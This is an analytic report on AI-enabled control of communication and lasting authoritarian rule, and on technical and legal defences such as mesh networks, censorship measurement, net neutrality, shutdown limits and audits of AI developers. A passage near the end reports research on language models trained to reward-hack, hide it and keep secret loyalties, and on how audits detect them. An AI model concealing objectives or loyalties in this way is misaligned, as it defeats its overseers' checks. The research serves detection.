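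The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that a regime could achieve permanent control in stages. It could secure itself for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Some arithmetic shows what this requires. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first decade. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per decade, it has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If instead each new term is twice as long as the one before and carries half the risk, the chance that the regime never falls is

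(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 0.81

Permanent rule therefore requires that the risk keep falling. If it levels off, even at 1 per cent per term, the regime will eventually lose power, though that could take a very long time because the terms keep getting longer. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, such as better forecasting and fewer surprises from new technology, but nobody can estimate how fast.

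### How much of this depends on communication

Controlling messages would help a regime most in the early stages. The later stages depend mainly on other kinds of power.

| What the regime has to do | How control of communication helps | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find its opponents | Observing messages and contacts | People or AI to interpret them |
| Keep opponents from organising | Blocking, delaying or editing their calls to act | Force against those who meet anyway |
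| Mislead courts, journalists and officials | Biased AI advice and edited reports | Their reliance on the same systems |
| Survive strikes and mutinies | Isolating the first people to refuse | Obedient AI to do their work |
| Outlast its leader | Very little | AI that keeps the leader's goals, or a much longer human life |
| Hold off other countries | Keeping out foreign news | Military superiority or a lasting agreement |

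A sufficiently powerful regime might not need to control communication. Hadshar points out that strikes and uprisings would have no effect once AI did all economic and military work, so the regime could let people complain and organise. MacAskill suggests that a future dictator could even design a population that sincerely supports the regime. In both cases, controlling communication would have helped the regime gain power but would not be what kept it in power.

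The long-run arguments are therefore weak evidence that today's chokepoints could secure permanent rule. They depend on AI that can replace soldiers, workers and officials and that reliably obeys its owner, whereas a government that controls only messages still needs people to do those jobs.

### Economic cost

A regime that restricts communication also makes its country poorer. Iran's 88-day shutdown cost about 3.5 billion dollars, at Factnameh's estimate of 40 million dollars a day. *Internet Freedom in Africa Remains Uneven in 2026 Despite Rising Access* (Njoya, 2026) puts the losses from shutdowns worldwide at 19.7 billion dollars. Governments have nonetheless repeatedly been willing to bear such losses for weeks or months.

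Capable AI would probably weaken this objection. A more accurate filter could remove a few calls to demonstrate and leave business messages alone. If AI also did most of the work, the economy would depend less on people communicating freely, and the government would lose less tax revenue by silencing them. The economic harm would matter most during the transition, while a country still needed skilled people who could leave.

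### New routes

People have repeatedly found new ways around controlled channels, such as VPNs and smuggled satellite terminals, but using them can be dangerous. Freedom House reports that Iranian authorities violently arrested a man they accused of owning a Starlink terminal, and that he died as a result.

AI could help people find new routes and help a regime detect them, so it is hard to say who would gain more. But nearly all these routes need something outside the regime's reach, such as a foreign server or a satellite. If one government controlled the whole world, an opponent with a new encryption tool would have nowhere safe to send a message. This objection therefore depends on other countries and companies remaining independent.

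### The ruler's need for honest information

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called a related problem the dictator's dilemma: people who fear a ruler hide what they think, so the ruler cannot tell how much support is real. Suppose a share *L* of the population is loyal and says so, while each disloyal person pretends to be loyal with probability *h*. The ruler then observes support of

*L* + (1 − *L*)*h*

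If *h* is 0.9, a ruler with 80 per cent real support sees 98 per cent support, and one with 40 per cent sees 94 per cent. The second ruler is in serious danger but sees almost the same figure.

Bad information can also ruin policy. During China's Great Leap Forward in the late 1950s, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. The state took grain based on those reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

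AI surveillance could partly solve this problem by reading what people write in private, where they are more honest, or by studying what they do. Xu's results suggest that surveillance has already helped Chinese officials identify activists. But people who know that software reads their private messages will start pretending there too. The ruler's AI could also be inaccurate, for example if its developers trained it on state media. A ruler could keep a separate, uncensored model, though someone would have to make sure it reported bad news accurately.

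This objection should therefore still largely hold if AI is only moderately capable. It would be much weaker if AI replaced human workers and soldiers, because being wrong about what people think would then do the ruler less harm. The ruler would still need honest reports from the AI itself.

### What happened after leaders fell

Internet freedom can recover when a ruler loses power. In its 2026 report, Freedom House recorded the largest improvement in Bangladesh, followed by the Gambia, whose ruler Yahya Jammeh lost power almost a decade ago. Bangladesh's score rose from 40 to 45 to 50 out of 100 over three editions. Press freedom has also improved in Syria since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Reporters Without Borders moved the country up 36 places to 141st in its 2026 ranking but called the new freedom fragile, according to Daily Sabah's *Syria marks significant progress in press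 freedom in 2026* (2026).

These cases show that control over communication does not always secure a government, but the tools usually outlast the government that used them. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, four of the five points that Bangladesh gained this year came from better internet access. The country had its first year without a shutdown since 2016, but a future government could impose another within hours. The interim government banned Hasina's party from the election, and by May 2026 more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges.

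In Iran, control of communication outlasted the leader's rule. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026), an article by Freedom House staff published on 21 March, lists Ayatollah Ali Khamenei among the autocrats removed from power. The national shutdown continued for another two months. Across the 38 countries in Freedom House's 2026 report, conditions worsened in 16 and improved in 8.

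Past recoveries are weak evidence about a regime with fully obedient AI, because Hasina's government and Assad's both depended on people who could desert them. The argument for lock-in rests on the assumption that a future ruler would not need such people.

### Rival powers

Other countries have often ended regimes that the people living under them could not. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's Reich after twelve years, though he had promised it would last a thousand. Hadshar adds that the Soviet Union had to compete with visibly richer countries that were run differently.

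Capable AI weakens this objection less than the others, as long as several powers have systems of similar quality. A rival power can shelter exiles, run servers for people inside a closed country and build AI that detects another government's deception. An equally well-equipped foreign army could still threaten a ruler whose obedient AI protected against mutiny.

Rivals could still fail to prevent lock-in. If one country gained a large enough lead in AI, it could dominate the rest. MacAskill also considers a world in which defence becomes much easier than attack, so that each regime could keep its own territory indefinitely. Hadshar raises the possibility that governments could use AI to enforce a permanent agreement not to interfere with one another. But she is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, because people tend to underestimate how circumstances might change. She also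 thinks such rule would be bad enough even if it lasted only ten years.

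## Technical and legal defences, and what each leaves exposed

Rival governments may eventually bring down a ruler who controls communication, but that does not help an organiser whose message has to arrive by Saturday. The organiser has several defences, each effective against only some kinds of interference.

| Defence | Observing | Blocking | Delaying | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | Hides the text, but not who contacts whom | Makes it harder to pick targets, but does not ensure delivery | Makes it harder to pick targets | Prevents unnoticed changes between the two devices |
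| Digital signature | No help | No help | No help | Reveals changes to the signed text |
| Numbered messages | No help | Reveal gaps in a series | No help | No help |
| Signed time of sending | No help | No help | Reveals late arrival | No help |
| Extra routes | Add possible observers | Help if different people control them | Help, since the first copy to arrive is enough | Let the recipient compare copies |
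| Outside measurement | Can reveal some interception | Reveals blocked sites and networks | Reveals throttling | Can reveal forged replies |
| Provenance records | May identify the author | No help | No help | Reveal changes to a file, if the record survives |
| Legal duty to carry | No help | Stops companies, but rarely governments | Same | Same |

Numbering works only if the organiser signs the numbers along with the text. Someone who receives messages 1, 2 and 4 then knows that the third is missing, but cannot tell whether there was a fifth. If a message signed at 11:45 arrives at 12:05, a relay may have held it back, or the recipient's phone may have been out of range. Either way, the recipient learns of the new meeting place too late to get there on time.

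### Five routes and one authority

Suppose the organiser sends the call by five routes, and censors block each one with an independent probability of 0.8. The message fails only if they block all five, so the chance that it gets through is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

compared with 0.2 for a single route. Now suppose that one authority can also shut all five at once, and does so with probability 0.5. The chance halves to 0.34.

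| Routes | Chance that the message gets through |
|---|---|
| One | 0.20 |
| Five, with no shared authority | 0.67 |
| Five, under the shared authority | 0.34 |
| Ten, under the shared authority | 0.45 |
| Five under the shared authority and one outside its reach | 0.47 |

Adding one route outside the authority's reach helps slightly more than adding five within it. The chance never exceeds 0.5, however many routes the organiser adds within the authority's reach. Whether the routes have independent owners therefore matters as much as how many routes there are. Two apps run by different companies may still depend on the same access provider.

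Extra routes also make the organiser easier to observe. If each of the five routes has an independent 10 per cent chance of being under surveillance, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them is.

### Satellites, mesh networks and federated services

During Iran's shutdown in January 2026, the usual tools for getting around filters failed because they all needed an ordinary internet connection. Aceto and colleagues examined two alternatives. The first was satellite internet. Civil rights groups had helped smuggle about 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran since 2022. At times, jamming destroyed up to 80 per cent of the data in some areas, but it hardly affected others. The Internet Society reports that Starlink kept a significant proportion of users online during Sudan's exam shutdowns.

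The second alternative was a mesh network, in which phones pass messages directly to one another, usually by Bluetooth. Each phone running the mesh app Bitchat has a range of up to 30 metres, according to Gizmodo. A message would need a chain of about 100 phones to cross three kilometres, unless someone carried it part of the way. BISI's *Bitchat* describes the app as useful in dense crowds but not for messaging across a city.

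Many people turn to these apps in a crisis. About 48,000 people in Nepal downloaded Bitchat on 8 September 2025, the day of the large protests. Noghteha, an Iranian version, had over 72,000 downloads from 8 to 10 January 2026. These figures do not measure how many people managed to send a message. Iran's internet had almost stopped by late evening on 8 January, so many who wanted Noghteha may have been too late to download it.

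The apps can also endanger their users. Researchers found critical security flaws in Bitchat in July 2025, and Aceto and colleagues note that neither app had undergone an independent security audit. *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025) reports that an earlier app, Bridgefy, failed to handle heavy protest traffic and did not keep its users anonymous.

In the simplest mesh networks, every phone copies every message to every phone it meets, which creates heavy traffic. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic (2026), in *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests*, review simulations in which so many phones transmitted at once that their signals collided. In another system, Anix, a message could take almost a day to reach 90 per cent of the network.

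A newer method divides the area into squares. The phones in each square choose one phone as leader, which exchanges messages with the other leaders. This takes far fewer transmissions, but fewer messages arrive when the crowd moves in certain ways. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic adapted the method to account for how well connected and how busy each phone is. In simulations, their version delivered about as many messages or slightly more, through fewer phones. But the leaders are small chokepoints, and police who seized them could cut the squares off from one another until the remaining phones chose new leaders.

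Federated services, such as email and the social network Mastodon, spread users across many servers with different owners. Someone whose server starts censoring can move to another and still reach people elsewhere. But users tend to gather on a few servers. Raman, Joglekar and colleagues found in *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) that 10 per cent of Mastodon's servers hosted almost half its users. Mitra and colleagues argue that decentralised technology tends to reproduce existing inequalities of power. Federation also doesn't help someone whose internet provider has cut their connection.

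### Measuring interference from outside

Independent measurement can show that a service is blocked or slow even when a government denies it. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) relies on volunteers who run its app on their own connections. The app tries to open a website, and OONI compares the result with a control measurement. Its software then estimates whether the site was blocked, down or working normally.

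OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship* reports that OONI has collected more than 3 billion measurements from 30,000 networks since 2012. Campaigners have used the data in High Court petitions in Pakistan and Kenya. But false positives are common, since a faulty server can look much like a blocked one, and coverage depends on where volunteers are willing to risk running tests. Encryption, which protects users against observation, has also made blocking harder to recognise, because users now often see an ordinary connection error instead of a page announcing the block.

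Measurements can also reveal equipment capable of editing web pages. OONI's volunteers on two Vodafone networks repeatedly received certificates from Allot, a maker of filtering equipment, instead of from the website they were trying to reach. Xynou (2026), in *New Report Documents Global Censorship of Women on Web*, considers this consistent with equipment that can intercept encrypted traffic, but the certificates do not show that anyone changed a page.

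IODA, the outage-measurement group, monitors whole networks and needs no volunteers inside the country. According to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), the group checks which networks announce routes, sends test signals to about 4.2 million blocks of addresses at least every ten minutes, and counts stray traffic from devices around the world. It cannot measure Iran's domestic network because the authorities would regard anyone running the tests there as seditious.

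Combining signals can still reveal a good deal. In April 2026, most of Iran remained cut off, but IODA recorded slightly more use of Google Maps, which was not available on the domestic network. Stray traffic from a mobile operator that sold "Internet Pro" also rose. Together, these changes suggested that privileged users were reaching the global internet.

Shutdowns are hard to study because nobody knows when to start measuring. Anonymous, Niere and colleagues (2026) have unusual data from June 2025 in *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* only because they were already studying Iran's filters. Aceto and colleagues point out that most monitors are based in the United States and get much of their funding there, so one government's decisions could weaken several of them at once.

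### Records of where a file came from

A provenance record is a signed history attached to a photograph, video or document. The main standard, C2PA, lets a camera sign a picture when someone takes it and editing software add a signed note of each change. The recipient can then check what happened to the file.

The record is easy to lose. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real. Cameras can also be made to sign pictures they did not take. Nikon suspended its signing service in September 2025 after a photographer found a way to do this with one of its cameras.

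A missing record proves little, and a valid one proves only what the signing device recorded. A record that identifies the camera can also endanger someone filming police violence.

### Duties to carry messages

Telephone companies in many countries are common carriers, which must serve everyone on equal terms. Net neutrality rules place a similar duty on internet providers. The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 requires providers to treat all traffic equally, whoever sends it and whatever it contains. They may block or slow particular traffic only to obey the law, to protect the network or to deal with exceptional congestion.

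Because of the first exception, the regulation restricts companies much more than governments. In March 2022, for instance, the EU itself banned the distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, including by internet providers.

The regulation remains in force, but the European Commission proposed in January 2026 to move parts of it into a new Digital Networks Act. In December, the proposal still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, according to Matheson's *Digital Networks Act* (2026). The Council of the EU noted in a progress report that member states welcomed the proposal's preservation of the core principles of net neutrality.

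The digital rights group epicenter.works objects to the removal of 18 of the regulation's 19 recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret a law, according to Tech Policy Press. In July, the group warned in *Digital Networks Act* (2026) that amendments drafted for a parliamentary committee would create loopholes for paid fast lanes. In *The Digital Networks Act’s Wrong Turn*, published by a technology industry group, Stecher (2026) complains instead that the lead rapporteur's report would entrench network fees and impose old telecoms rules on new companies. These disputes are mostly about money, but paid fast lanes would also give providers a lawful reason to carry some messages more slowly than others.

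The United States has no federal net-neutrality rules. In January 2025, an appeals court ruled that the FCC lacked the authority to impose them. The ruling left in place an older rule that requires providers to disclose how they manage traffic (Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025)). California and Washington have their own net-neutrality laws, which still applied in October 2025 and influenced providers nationwide (Perkins Coie's *Why the FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* (2025)).

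### Duties for platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to exchange messages with smaller rivals that request it, without weakening encryption. This duty has applied to WhatsApp since March 2024. In November 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced the first two partners, the little-known services BirdyChat and Haiket.

In Arthur's model of competing services, interoperability removes the advantage of having more users. If people on either service can reach everyone, a newcomer picks the service worth 5 points over the one worth 3, however many people have joined each. In practice, users have to switch interoperability on, it covers only Europe, and it doesn't help a Russian who wants to leave Max.

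The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and explain the main factors behind their rankings. Users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an outside body. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Those decisions would have stood without an appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't show that half of all removals are wrong.

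Large platforms must also give researchers access to public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The data helps researchers find hidden changes to rankings, but only if they know what to look for.

### Limits on shutdowns

International law already restricts shutdowns. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* (2026) states that the United Nations considers cutting people off from the internet a violation of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Iran and Russia have ratified. Even so, the Internet Society counted ten shutdowns in progress on 29 October 2026.

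National courts can rule a block unlawful, but often only after it has ended. In May 2024, the French government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia for two weeks during riots. France's highest administrative court ruled the block unlawful in April 2025. It held that a government may cut off such a service only in exceptional circumstances, for a limited period, and when no less restrictive technical measure is immediately available. The government had set no end date and had not tried anything milder first. The ruling came more than ten months after the block had ended, so it could only discourage future blocks.

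India has had detailed limits for longer. Its Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that officials must publish shutdown orders and may not suspend the internet indefinitely. Each order can now last no more than 15 days, and a committee has to review it. But that committee consists of senior civil servants, and officials can issue a new order when the old one expires. Officials in the state of Manipur used repeated orders to keep mobile internet off for most of seven months in 2023. India still had 65 shutdowns in 2025, so the rules do not seem to have made officials reluctant to order them.

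### Rules and audits for AI developers

Davidson and colleagues, who warned that AI could help a small group seize power, want developers to publish and enforce rules against helping with coups, and to audit models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but think some would be hard for a leader to remove alone.

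Some developers have published related rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits their use for mass surveillance, for persecution or to erode participation in civic processes. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026), they should refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power. However, the constitution covers only general-access models, so it excludes some that Anthropic trains for specialised uses.

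In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media for protests. By the time of the ban, ChatGPT had already helped with this work. The tool itself seems to have run on other companies' models, including Meta's open-weight Llama, so losing access to ChatGPT would not have stopped it from working.

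Researchers have also tested audits, mostly in artificial settings. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

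*AuditBench* (2026) addresses the problem of loyalty more directly. It provides a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and do not admit them when asked. How often an automated auditor found the behaviour depended greatly on how the researchers had trained it into the model. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviours harder for the auditor to find.

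These results show that audits can find hidden objectives, particularly when auditors have deep access. They are weaker evidence that audits would find objectives hidden by an executive who controls the training data, the audit and a more capable model than the auditors have. Davidson and colleagues expect detection to be very difficult in that case.

Disclosing an assistant's hidden instructions is simpler. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI publishes Grok's. But users have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Apple publishes a log of the software on the servers that run some of its AI features, and an iPhone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software from that log. Developers could use the same method to prove which instructions an assistant is using. Users still wouldn't know whether training had biased the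 model.

Buying message filters from several suppliers can make a network operator less safe unless it requires the filters to agree before blocking a message. Suppose an operator uses filters from three suppliers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to the same faction. If any one filter can block a message alone, the chance that the faction can block messages is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single supplier. If two filters have to agree, it falls to 0.7 per cent. The benefit of requiring agreement disappears if all three suppliers have built their filters on the same underlying model.

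### Filters that protect people

Few people want a relay that delivers everything. The security company Kaspersky estimated that about 47 per cent of the world's email in 2024 was spam. Networks also have to discard traffic that attackers send to overwhelm websites, including those of dissidents.

A strict duty to carry messages can conflict with spam filtering. In 2018, the FCC decided that text messaging was not a common-carrier service, partly so that phone companies could keep blocking spam. Critics pointed out that Verizon had refused to carry an abortion rights group's text messages in 2007 and reversed its decision only after press coverage.

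The case for central moderation is also strong. A large company can see a fraud campaign across millions of accounts and employ specialists to stop it. Meta says it closed 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. A small independent server has much less data and fewer staff. Thiel and DiResta (2023), in *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, searched about 325,000 posts from Mastodon and similar services over two days and found 112 matches with known images of child sexual abuse. They blamed a lack of shared detection tools, which small servers could in principle adopt while remaining independent.

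Some protective measures do not require reading messages. In April 2020, WhatsApp limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one further chat at a time, and reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70 per cent. WhatsApp introduced the limit to slow rumours, but it would also slow a widely forwarded call to demonstrate.

Governments can also deliberately misuse protective rules. Freedom House reports that repressive leaders have already tried to use social media age-check laws for surveillance. Even limited exceptions to privacy therefore cause long disputes. In July 2026, the European Parliament voted for a narrower version of the exemption that lets companies voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse (European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026)).

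A filter with no political purpose can still have political effects. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020* (2022), researchers signed up for American candidates' emails. Gmail marked about 68 per cent of right-wing candidates' emails as spam, but only 8 per cent of left-wing candidates' emails. Outlook and Yahoo marked a larger share of the left-wing emails as spam, though the gap was smaller. The Republican Party complained to the Federal Election Commission, which found no evidence that Google had acted for electoral reasons and dismissed the complaint in 2023.

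### Notice, appeal, outside review and expiry

The spam folder is a good example of accountable filtering because users can see what the filter stopped and appeal immediately by moving a message back to the inbox. Anyone can also repeat the researchers' test. The imbalance would have been harder to measure if Gmail had silently deleted the candidates' emails.

Appeals to the company that made the decision are less reliable. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. Google had notified him and let him appeal, but nobody outside the company could overrule its decision.

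Notice can be harmful. Telling fraudsters why a filter caught them, for example, helps them avoid it. Outside review matters more in such cases. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation gives internet providers a confidential list of pages containing child sexual abuse images. In December 2008, it listed a Wikipedia article because of an album cover, and many British users lost access to it, often without an explanation. The foundation reversed the decision within days, after public criticism. People noticed the block because Wikipedia is popular and its editors investigated, but an obscure website might have stayed on the list. An independent inspector with access to the whole list could catch such mistakes without publishing it.

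Expiry dates matter most for emergency powers, because the government must then justify a block again to keep it in place. As Manipur shows, an expiry date achieves little if the same officials can renew the order themselves. It would be a stronger limit if renewal required a vote in parliament or a judge's approval, with the burden of proof on the government.

The reviewers also have to be independent of whoever wants control. In May 2026, for example, Iran's administrative court used its power against the committee that was restoring internet access.
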